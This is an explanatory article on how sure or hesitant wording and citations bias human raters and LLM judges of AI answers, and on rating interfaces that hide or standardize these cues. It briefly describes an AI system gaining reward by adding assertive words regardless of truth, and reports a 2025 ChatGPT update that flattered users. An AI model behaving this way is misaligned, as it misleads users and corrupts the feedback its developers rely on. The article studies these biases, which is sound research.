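# Hiding confidence wording, hedges and citations from the people who rate AI answers

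## What is hidden from raters, and why?

Companies that build AI chat systems pay raters to compare two answers to the same question or score a single answer, and use these judgments to test their systems and train the next versions. A rater who doesn't know the subject well has to rely partly on how sure an answer sounds and what sources it names. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that assertive wording skews how many factual errors people perceive. One remedy is a rating interface that hides confidence wording, hedges and citations, or puts them in a uniform format, until the rater has decided whether the claims are true.

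### From a rating to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training process in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's question. They then collect records of which of two answers raters preferred (preference data) and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how good it is. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

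The middle step can be very large. Meta gathered over a million comparisons for Llama 2, a chat model it released in 2023, according to *Llama 2* (2023). For each one, a rater wrote a prompt and picked the better of two responses. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters, so any habit in their choices carries over to answers that none of them read.

A preference record also contains little information. Some interfaces let raters grade how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, but the developers there still reduced each judgment to "A beat B" before training the reward model. A rater who picked A because its facts were right leaves the same record as one who picked A because it sounded sure.

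The standard formula for fitting a reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, makes it possible to see what happens next. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose, in an invented example, that raters compare many pairs of answers that are identical except for an added "definitely" in one, and they choose that one 60% of the time. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of the answer with "definitely". The AI system can then raise its score by 0.41 by adding the word, whether or not the claim is true. In real preference data, answers differ in many ways at once, but a consistent preference among raters still pushes the scores in the same direction.

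Ratings change products that people use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI thought that several changes together caused the problem, and that user feedback had probably amplified it because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The case supports a link between ratings and model behavior, but it involved flattery and feedback from ordinary users, so it doesn't settle how ratings affect confident wording.

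Preference data now comes from LLM judges, which are language models that do the rater's job, as well as from people. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one comparison at a dollar or more for a human, sometimes above ten dollars, and at less than a cent for an LLM judge. Developers therefore use LLM judges heavily, though they still pay people.

Even a careful preference doesn't reliably show whether an answer is correct, because the preferred answer only has to be better than the one beside it, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. An interface that hides cues therefore needs to collect a content verdict, the rater's judgment of whether the claims are correct, before the cues appear.

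### The cues

Confidence markers are words that signal certainty, such as "definitely" or "I am sure". *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) groups them under "strengtheners" and includes a less obvious type, verbs like "realize" and "know". A writer who says "we realize it's Paris" takes the truth of the claim for granted without asserting it.

Hedges such as "probably", "I think" and "it could be" signal the speaker's doubt. Zhou and colleagues also count words like "about" as weakeners, but "about 330 metres" is a less precise claim than "330 metres", however sure the speaker is. An interface that hides doubt should therefore leave "about" in place. A claim with neither a confidence marker nor a hedge is a plain statement. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested LLM judges on three versions of the same answers, one with a strengthener,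 one with a weakener and one with no marker.

Finding these words automatically is easy, within limits. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists twelve hedges and seven "boosters", including "clearly" and "absolutely". Its matching rule skips a word if a negation appears in the three words before it, since "not clearly" doesn't signal confidence.

Numerical confidence is a stated probability, as in "I am 90% sure". It is the easiest cue to standardize because it is already a number, and some designers want chatbots to use it everywhere. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages with category labels and ordinary sentences as ways to tell users how reliable an answer is.

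An authority cue is anything that makes an answer seem more credible because of its source, such as a citation, a link or the name of an institution. Authority cues can overlap with confidence markers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists "Experts agree that" and "Studies have proven that" as markers of certainty, but these phrases also appeal to expert authority without naming anyone a rater could look up. A masking tool should probably remove them. A link to a real page is a harder case because the rater can open it and check.

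The name of the AI model that wrote an answer is also an authority cue, and researchers already routinely hide it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two graduate students rated the output of several AI models with the models' identities hidden and randomized. The raters lost little by not seeing the names, since they had a reference answer to compare with for much of the work. Raters of everyday chatbot answers usually have no reference answer, so it is less obvious that cues should be hidden from them.

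### One answer in four interfaces

Suppose a user asks for some basic facts about the Eiffel Tower and gets this (invented) reply:

> The Eiffel Tower definitely opened in 1899. It is probably about 330 metres tall. I am 90% sure that it has three levels open to visitors. According to the City of Paris (link), Gustave Eiffel's company built it.

The answer is most emphatic about the date, which is wrong. The tower opened in 1889. The other three claims are true.

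**When nothing is hidden**, the rater sees the reply as written. The rater usually picks the better of two such replies or scores one reply from 1 to 5. On the example scale in Lambert, a 5 means the reply is correct, clear and notably helpful. The rater never has to say whether 1899 is right.

**Cues masked.** Masking hides a cue and leaves the claim visible:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. It is about 330 metres tall. It has three levels open to visitors. Gustave Eiffel's company built it.

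The rater now judges each sentence for correctness. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) has a suitable set of labels, with raters marking sentences as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. They could search online, and they marked a sentence accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate. They could also record their confidence in each rating, which is useful here because it separates the rater's doubt from the doubt expressed in the answer.

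Masking has removed the unjustified "definitely" from the date, as intended. It has also turned "probably about 330 metres" into a plain assertion, which can sound fairly confident too.

**Cues standardized.** Here the rater sees each claim as a plain statement, with the confidence and the source moved into columns that look the same for every answer:

| Claim | Stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
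| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. | 95% | none |
| It is about 330 metres tall. | 70% | none |
| It has three levels open to visitors. | 90% | none |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | not stated | link |

The rater gives the same labels as with the masked text but can take the columns into account. Only the 90% comes from the reply itself. The 95% and the 70% are illustrative translations of "definitely" and "probably", and someone has to choose such numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a group of language models to score how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, based on its wording and not on what they know about the subject. The researchers give the models examples of phrases that people have already scored, so that the numbers match how the wording sounds to a human reader.

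Standardizing confidence wording removes differences in tone but keeps most or all of the information, so a rater can still defer to a stated confidence such as 95%. *When Should I Trust This?* reviews earlier research which found that numerical confidence can help people perform better and trust a system more appropriately, but that people can also find it hard to interpret and act on.

**Staged reveal.** The rater works through the answer in a fixed order:

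1. The masked reply appears. The rater labels each claim and states a confidence in each label, and the interface saves these content verdicts.
2. The original reply appears, with "definitely", "probably", the 90% and the link restored. The rater decides whether the wording fits the verdicts (was "definitely" justified?) and whether the linked page supports the claim beside it.
3. The rater may revise any verdict and gives the reply an overall score. The interface keeps the revised verdicts next to the originals.

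A rater who looked up the opening date in step 1 has already marked the claim inaccurate, and can mark the reply down in step 2 for being sure and wrong. If another rater had the right date but changed the label after reading "definitely", the developers can see that the word changed the rater's judgment. Only this version of the interface gives them that record.

Parts of this design have been in use for years. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had 34 raters examine answers from four AI search engines. Raters first scored each answer's fluency and helpfulness without seeing its citations. They then picked out the statements that needed a source and opened the citations to judge whether each gave its statement full, partial or no support. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), raters first said whether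 they could understand an AI-written text on its own. Only if they could did they see the source document and judge whether it supported everything in the text. The researchers found it crucial to hide the source at first because this made raters stricter about unclear writing.

Neither project collected a verdict on content in its first stage, since helpfulness and clarity are different from truth. The projects show that a staged interface is practical and that a visible source can soften at least one kind of judgment.

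In the 2008 letter *Sequential Unmasking*, Dan Krane and ten colleagues proposed that forensic DNA analysts interpret and document the crime-scene sample before they see a suspect's profile. Seeing the profile first could bias their interpretation.

More steps mean more instructions, which raters can miss. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched 20 people use four common rating formats. Most participants struggled to find the task instructions and rating definitions. After a redesign, two of five new participants still had trouble finding the definitions. The samples are tiny, but if raters need to know what "unsupported" means at a particular step, the interface should display the definition there.

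### What hiding might gain and lose

The value of hiding these cues depends on whether it improves judgments of correctness and whether it removes information raters should have.

Masking needs to help raters tell true claims from false ones. If it only makes them more suspicious, they will catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, and the preference data may be no more accurate than before. Visible cues can also fail to help raters make this distinction. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a finding that hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept AI answers without making them more accurate, which suggests that it made them warier of good and bad answers alike.

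Hiding confidence wording loses more information when the speaker is better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated speaker attaches "70%" to a hundred claims, about seventy of them are true. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measures this for words by collecting all of a model's answers that contain a given marker, such as "probably", and computing the share that are correct. If a model is right 95% of the time when it writes "definitely" and 70% of the time when it writes "probably", a rater who can't check the facts can use those words to judge how likely each claim is to be true. If the share is 80% for both words, they don't help the rater decide which claim to believe, and hiding them loses no information for that purpose.

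Citations raise a similar problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews evidence that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, and evidence that citations can increase trust even when the sources only weakly support the answer. A rater who reads the cited page might benefit a good deal, but one who only notices the link might judge the answer less accurately than if there were no link.

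Masking also prevents raters from judging how an answer expresses doubt, which is part of its quality apart from whether its facts are right. A reply that attaches "definitely" to the wrong opening date is worse than one that attaches "I think" to the same date, because "I think" gives the user a reason to check. A rater who sees only the masked text has to give the two replies the same score.

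## How much does sure or hesitant wording change what raters judge correct?

Raters who have to find mistakes on their own report far fewer in assertive text. In one small test, the wording had almost no effect on the ratings of people who had the correct answer in front of them. It did affect several LLM judges under the same conditions, and they rejected many correct answers that contained a hedge.

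### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

The early evidence comes from Hosking and colleagues, who had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They added an instruction to some requests, and raters saw only the resulting text. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well. Another asked it to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more asked for simple or complex language. For comparison, the models also wrote outputs with no added instruction.

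The experiment produced 1,500 outputs and collected 7,200 annotations from online raters. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked which error types from a list were present, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third group scored how assertive and how complex each output was. Telling a model to sound sure might also make it write more falsehoods, so the researchers checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

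For factual errors, they got these figures:

| Instruction to the model | Outputs the raters marked as factually wrong | Outputs the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. They marked errors about one-eleventh as often as the researchers did in assertive outputs, and more than half as often in cautious ones. The pattern also held for "inconsistency" errors, where an output misstates information from the user's request. The raters' rate for these errors was lower than the researchers' by 16.7 percentage points for assertive outputs, 10.3 points with no instruction and 6.0 points for cautious outputs.

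Raters reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in the baseline outputs, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Hesitant wording may have made raters suspicious of true claims, or it may have prompted them to check more carefully and catch more real errors. The published rates can't show which happened, because they don't show whether raters and researchers marked the same outputs. If hesitant wording does make raters check more carefully, hiding it removes that benefit.

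The researchers checked only 300 outputs themselves, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction before they removed refusals. The percentages in the table fit 6 wrong outputs out of 48 for the cautious instruction, 12 out of 59 for the baseline and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one. The apparent rise in errors from baseline to assertive therefore comes mostly from two outputs. The raters' figures come from a few hundred outputs per instruction and are less affected by chance. The safest reading is that, under every instruction, raters reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and that they reported about half as many in assertive outputs as in baseline ones even though the assertive outputs were probably no more accurate.

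The hidden instructions also changed more than the wording. Under the cautious instruction, the share of outputs that refused a reasonable request rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the comparison above, and including them barely changed the conclusions. Other outputs could also differ in content. When one request asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model under the cautious instruction responded that it knew little about it and explained how to make regular gin, so the answer was worse as well as less confident. Another weakness is that the "expert" labels came from the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that these labels aren't strictly unbiased.

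Assertive outputs also got better overall scores. The correlation between assertiveness and quality scores was 0.68 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.53 for complexity and quality. Different people scored assertiveness and quality, so the correlation doesn't come from individual raters giving similar scores to both. Raters may reward assertive writing, or good answers may sound assertive because they are good. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with a reward model, sounded more assertive than Command 52B. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that training on ratings raises assertiveness faster than quality. It is preliminary because the two models differ in other ways too.

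An earlier experiment in the same project suggests how tone might affect a factual verdict. The researchers mixed in outputs that a model had written for a different request, and instructed raters to judge facts regardless of the request. There was no reason for the facts in these off-topic outputs to be worse, but raters still marked them as factually wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence each specific judgment. If so, masking would remove one source of that impression but leave others, such as complex vocabulary.

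### The same claim with and without a hedge

Few studies with people have kept an answer's claim the same and changed only its wording, which is how to isolate the wording's effect. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found three studies that varied how confident an AI system appeared, with an average of 151 participants. Only one varied the phrasing, comparing "I'm not sure, but…" with "The answer is…". The others used numerical scores or compared right and wrong answers.

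No human study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked raters to judge, without an answer key, the correctness of ordinary written answers that differ only in whether they hedge. Three experiments come close.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, participants played the role of a person telling an AI system which puzzle piece to place. Without seeing the board, they read the AI system's message and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the system had picked the right piece. One group of 42 people read messages that described the chosen piece. Another group of 42 read the same messages, but the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, had added an expression of uncertainty to the messages for about half of the wrong moves. On those moves, the hedge cut the average estimate from 63 to 46 and the share of participants who would let the move stand from 59% to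 34%.

Another group read hedges that the researchers had placed using the model's own reported uncertainty. Some of the hedged moves were correct, and for those the average estimate fell from 82 to 59 and acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. This comparison covers only 13 moves, and the researchers didn't test it statistically. Still, a hedge seems to lower the estimate for a claim by roughly 10 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, even when the claim is true.

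Raters of written answers may react differently, because the puzzle participants knew the target pattern and could check the message by comparing the described piece with it. The participants were also deciding whether to intervene in a task, while a rater usually scores a finished text.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, used replies closer to ordinary chatbot answers. They had a language model rewrite the same reply in hedged, neutral and definitive versions. In one hedged example, the AI system answers a question about the 2016 Summer Olympics with "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro". The definitive versions used phrases like "undoubtedly" and "I can confidently say". The 304 participants rated how likely a claim was to be true before and after reading the reply. The researchers measured how many points each person moved toward the AI system's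 position, so going from 40 to 70 on a claim the reply supports counts as 30 points.

People moved 10.6 points on average after a hedged reply, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after a definitive one. They moved in the opposite direction from the reply in 553 trials with hedged replies, 429 with neutral ones and 425 with definitive ones. The statistical tests compare each version with the hedged one, so they support the claim that a hedge makes a reply less convincing. They don't establish that "undoubtedly" makes a reply less convincing than neutral wording, though people moved less on average after definitive replies.

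The figures are a limited guide to rating because they measure how far people changed their own minds, not how they judged the answer. They also combine factual claims with opinions. The AI system was always right on the factual claims, so the experiment can't show whether hedges help people resist a wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues seem to disagree about assertive wording, but they changed different things. Hosking and colleagues asked for an authoritative manner throughout a long text, while Wu and colleagues added phrases to a short reply. A text can sound authoritative without words like "definitely", and a masking tool can delete such words more easily than it can change the manner of a text. Removing a hedge may also change the verdict more than removing a confidence marker, since it turns a claim that people doubt into a plain one that they tend to believe.

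How much a hedge matters also depends on whether people notice it. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, participants rated replies as confident whether the wording was confident or tentative. One tentative reply was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." The replies concerned different complaints, so the comparison isn't matched, but people may hardly notice the doubt in a single "probably" before a reassuring diagnosis. The puzzle hedges were much more noticeable, and lowered ratings of how confident the AI system sounded by 50 points out of 100.

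The remaining experiment, a small human test in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, is the only one of the three in which people judged whether written answers were correct. The researchers took 100 answers to factual questions and prepared three versions of each, one with a confidence marker, one with a hedge and one plain. Nine people took part, three for each version. Their verdicts were accurate 87.3% of the time for both plain answers and those with confidence markers, and 87.0% of the time for those with hedges.

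The researchers conclude that these markers don't bias human judges, but three people per version is too few to support such a broad conclusion. More importantly, the participants had a reference answer for every question, so they only had to check whether two answers matched and didn't need to treat the speaker's tone as a clue. The test shows that wording can lose its influence when raters have an answer key. It doesn't contradict Hosking and colleagues, whose raters had to look facts up.

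### Reliance on confident phrases in four languages

The experiments above were in English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether the same phrases have the same effect in other languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Every participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. After each question, participants saw only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "It is most likely". They then chose whether to use the AI system's answer or look up the answer themselves later.

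The phrases came from language models answering exam questions. For each language, the researchers used five phrases that sounded sure, five that sounded unsure and fifteen in between, plus five plain openings. They also measured how often a model was wrong when it used a confidence marker. They multiplied this by the share of participants who relied on such phrases, to estimate how often a person would rely on a confident answer that was wrong. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the results were:

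| Language | Reliance on confident phrases | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The estimates were much higher for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that made more mistakes. They ran from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

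Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on a confident phrase equally often whether the answer behind it is right or wrong. This was true by design in the experiment, because participants never saw the answers. Raters do see the answer and sometimes know it is wrong, so the estimates are probably too high for rating work. The experiment measures how much a phrase affects reliance when people have no other information.

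GPT-4o used hedges in 59% of the Japanese answers that carried a marker of confidence or doubt, far more than in English. Yet participants relied on answers with every kind of marker, hedges included, more often in Japanese than in English. Earlier linguistic research found that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge may be a weaker sign of real doubt to them.

An interface that standardizes confidence would therefore need a separate table of phrases and probabilities for each language. If it gave "I think" the same probability in English and Japanese, it would misstate how Japanese readers understand the phrase. A correction developed with English-speaking raters also may not suit raters elsewhere.

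### LLM judges and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* mainly tested LLM judges. Its benchmark, EMBER, measures how often a judge changes its verdict when only the sure or hesitant wording changes. One part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to check, as the nine people did. Human annotators had edited the answers containing such wording so that they sounded natural.

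The researchers tested five judge models from OpenAI and Meta, all from 2024 or earlier. When GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7% of the plain versions, 91.2% of those with confidence markers, and only 73.7% of the hedged ones. Hedging made it better at catching wrong answers, as it rejected 88.6% of the hedged versions and 82.1% of the plain ones. There were 844 correct answers and 156 wrong ones, so compared with plain wording, hedging led GPT-4o to make about 160 more mistakes on correct answers and about 10 fewer on wrong ones.

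The penalty for hedging varied a lot. GPT-4o accepted 88.9% of a Microsoft chatbot's correct answers when they were plain and still accepted 82.3% when they were hedged. The smallest judge, Llama 3 8B, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 47.8% when they were hedged. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of those same GPT-4 answers when they were hedged. The researchers also tried different prompts for the judges, and some helped, but none removed the problem.

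EMBER's other part gives the judge two outputs for the same instruction, one right and one wrong, and asks it to pick the right one. It covers 823 instructions. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so that a habit of favoring whichever output came first would cancel out. The share of correct picks changed with the wording:

| Wording of the two outputs | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 93.3% | 77.0% |
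| Right one plain, wrong one hedged | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Right one hedged, wrong one plain | 88.3% | 46.8% |

Llama 3 8B did worse than chance when the right output had the hedge. Confidence markers also made judges less likely to pick an output, but the effect was smaller. GPT-4o picked the right output 90.9% of the time when that output had a confidence marker and the wrong one was plain. For most of these judges, a plain statement did best, a confidence marker came next and a hedge did worst. The three versions moved people's beliefs in a similar order in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

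Hedges can reverse a ranking of models. When Llama 3 70B compared outputs from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons. After the researchers inserted hedges into GPT-4o's outputs only, GPT-4o won 22.8%.

### A penalty that mostly vanished

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tried to extend this result to other languages but got a different one. They began with a pilot of 80 items based on five questions, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). The judge accepted 19 of 20 correct answers in direct wording (95%) and 12 of 20 correct answers with a hedge (60%).

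The researchers then reviewed the errors and found that some of their sentence templates, especially in Hindi, were unnatural or ambiguous enough that a judge could plausibly have misread them. They rewrote the templates, added automatic checks and built a larger benchmark called PolyJudge-Uncertain. It has 320 questions in four language varieties, each with a right and a wrong answer in both a direct and a hedged version, for a total of 5,120 items. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, again had a reference answer.

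The pilot's penalty for hedging almost disappeared on the repaired benchmark. GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.84% of correct answers worded directly and 99.92% of those with a hedge. It made ten mistakes in the whole set, none because of hedging. Seven occurred because the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer where the reference was "Moon". The repaired benchmark also used many more questions than the pilot, so Datta and Baitalik can't say how much of the change came from the templates alone.

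This doesn't overturn the penalties in EMBER, which used longer answers, different judges and sometimes stronger hedges. One EMBER example opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" before naming an actor. A judge might take that as a failure to answer. PolyJudge-Uncertain used milder wording, such as "I think" and "probably", in single sentences. The penalty depends on the hedge, so a rating interface might need to treat a near-refusal differently from a "probably".

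### Why pairwise ratings are more exposed

The part of the effect that survived the repairs appeared when GPT-4o-mini compared two answers. It could pick one or declare a tie. Datta and Baitalik ran 1,280 comparisons of each kind:

| The two answers | Direct wording won | Hedged wording won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged one correct, direct one wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

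Datta and Baitalik call the direct wording "assertive", but these answers are plain statements. Their result shows that "Paris" does better than "probably Paris", but not whether "definitely Paris" would do better still.

The judge still put correctness first, choosing a hedged truth over a plain falsehood in all but three comparisons. When both answers were right, it called a tie only four times, even though its task was to choose the more correct answer. It was able to call ties, and did so in 89% of the comparisons between two wrong answers. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the judge may have preferred plain wording because it looks more like the short reference answer. The preference would then be partly a result of this format, and they don't claim that it extends to longer answers or conversation.

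The same judge had accepted practically all of the correct answers in both wordings when asked about each one separately. Those separate verdicts would show no difference between "Paris" and "probably Paris". Someone who saw only the comparisons would learn that "Paris" won almost every time, but not that the two answers were equally correct.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how strongly that could affect a reward model. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the plain answers won 1,278 to 2, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(1,278/2), or about 6.5. The invented "definitely" that won 60% of its comparisons produced a gap of 0.41. The exact figure of 6.5 depends on four ties and deserves little weight, but with a gap anywhere near that size, a hedged answer would lose almost every comparison with an equally correct unhedged one.

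As models improve, both answers in a pair are more often correct, so more comparisons are decided by something other than correctness, such as length, tone or a hedge. If two answers are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, both are right in 36% of pairs. At 95%, both are right in about 90% of pairs. In practice the share is higher, because two answers to the same easy question tend to be right together.

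It is not known whether human raters break ties in the same way. The raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues saw two outputs side by side, but they scored each one separately, and the outputs differed in content. Developers could find out at low cost by mixing pairs that differ only by a hedge into their raters' normal work and counting how often raters prefer the answer without the hedge. They would need to allow ties and include pairs with no answer key, since the key may be why the nine human judges in the EMBER test were so steady.

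## What do citations do to ratings, and what is lost if they are hidden?

A citation in an AI answer gives a claim the credibility of its source and lets the reader check it. Members of the public tend to trust an answer more when it has citations, but in an experiment that tracked their behavior, they looked at the citations in only about a tenth of the answers that had any. Researchers comparing answers to scientific questions favored fewer citations to a wider range of papers. Hiding citations altogether removes the evidence along with the source's authority, but an interface can instead hide the source's name and keep the passage that supports the claim.

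### Trust in answers with random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 online participants to type in ten questions each and rate their trust in each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers cut long answers to three sentences. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Valid citations came from a web search on the answer, while random ones came from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a small number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address.

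Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't statistically significant, so having a citation at all mattered more than having several.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, and it is unclear whether they trusted them more than answers with no citations. After adjusting for age, education and similar traits, Ding and colleagues estimated that a valid citation raised trust by 0.39 points and that a random one raised it by 0.27 points less, which puts random citations about 0.13 points above no citation. They conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but 0.13 is small next to the uncertainty in the two estimates behind it, which have standard errors of about 0.09 each. The direct test they report covers only the answers whose random citations a participant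 had looked at. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the 7.73 for answers without citations.

Participants looked at a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. Anyone who didn't look saw the same numbered marker whether the link was valid or random, so the 0.27-point gap must come from the answers where someone looked, or from chance differences between the two groups. More citations prompted more people to look. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 looked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Participants also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they checked when they already had doubts.

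A much larger experiment gives firmer evidence that bad links can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search results on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules, to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some saw Google's AI-written summaries with reference links and others saw them without. The links raised people's trust and their willingness to share the summary, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people with less education.

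That experiment measured trust by combining five ratings, including how accurate and how complete the summary seemed, so the measure is close to what a rater has to decide. But the participants weren't paid to find errors, and most of the topics were broad policy questions that a few minutes of checking wouldn't settle.

### Twelve thousand votes on answers with web sources

Preference data shows the same attraction to citations. Search Arena is a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous AI systems that search the web. Users read both answers, which contain clickable links, and vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed 12,652 votes from seven weeks in spring 2025. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula so that the gap between two answers' scores also depended on differences in features such as length and number of citations.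 Each feature's coefficient is the amount that one unit of difference adds to the gap.

The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer one unit ahead on citations should win about 55% of the time against an otherwise equal answer.

The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the claims in about 800 of the conversations. A language model split each answer into claims, read the page cited for each one and labeled the page as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim. Human experts checked a subset of the labels.

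| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of beating an otherwise equal answer |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |
| More contradicting citations | not significant | – |

Answers with more irrelevant citations did about as well as answers with more supporting ones. Many of the irrelevant citations were to pages on a related subject, or were attached to claims that went slightly beyond the page, so a voter would have had to read the page closely to notice the problem. The result for contradicting citations could mean that voters caught them, or only that there were too few to measure their effect.

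Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational". Nobody assigned citations to answers at random, so answers with more of them might also have been better in other ways. The researchers note that accuracy and coverage may correlate with the number of citations. One AI system came in two versions, and the one that took in more search results won 63.9% of its comparisons, against 57.6% for the other. It also cited more sources, but voters may have preferred it because its answers were better informed, not because of the extra citations. Longer answers also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.334, and they have more room for citations.

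The link was strongest when users asked for analysis and wasn't significant when they asked for guidance, such as help with a faulty program. This may be because users can try out a fix but can't easily test an analysis.

### Two real cases of standardizing and masking

Search Arena also reports a randomized test of standardizing citation style. Each company's AI system displays citations in its own way, which could reveal which system wrote an answer. The website therefore randomly showed answers in either the company's own style or one uniform style. The style had no significant effect on votes or on the ranking of the systems.

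Because the choice was random, this is good evidence that the look of a citation matters little. However, the uniform style left the number of links and the names of the websites visible. Making all citations look alike probably won't weaken their effect.

In a side experiment, the same team hid all inline citations while comparing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in Text Arena, the site's general chat section. Users there don't expect sources, and the team wanted to avoid biasing their votes. Out of 544 comparisons, the version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and 245 were ties. On requests to look up a fact, the version with search did significantly better.

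So the text alone let users recognize some of the benefit of searching. In those cases, the answers tended to contain more exact dates and figures. The experiment had no matching group that saw the citations, so it is unclear how many votes the masking changed.

### Researchers preferred fewer citations

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar website for scientific questions. When a researcher asks a question, the site finds up to 30 relevant excerpts from papers and gives the same excerpts to two AI models. Each model writes a long answer with citations, and the researcher votes. Because formatting can sway votes, Zhao and colleagues told the models to avoid bold type and bullet points, and used another language model to clean up any remaining formatting.

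Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 of these votes. They kept comparisons in which one answer clearly won and both contained at least one citation. They then separated two features that are easy to confuse. Citation count is the number of citations in an answer. Citation diversity measures how widely they are spread over different sources:

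diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer with eight citations has a diversity of 3 if it cites eight papers once each, 2 if it cites four papers twice each, and 0 if it cites only one paper.

An answer with a higher citation count was less likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while one with higher citation diversity was more likely to win, by 1.8 points. These effects are modest, but so were the others in the analysis. For example, having more content that the other answer lacked added 4.2 points.

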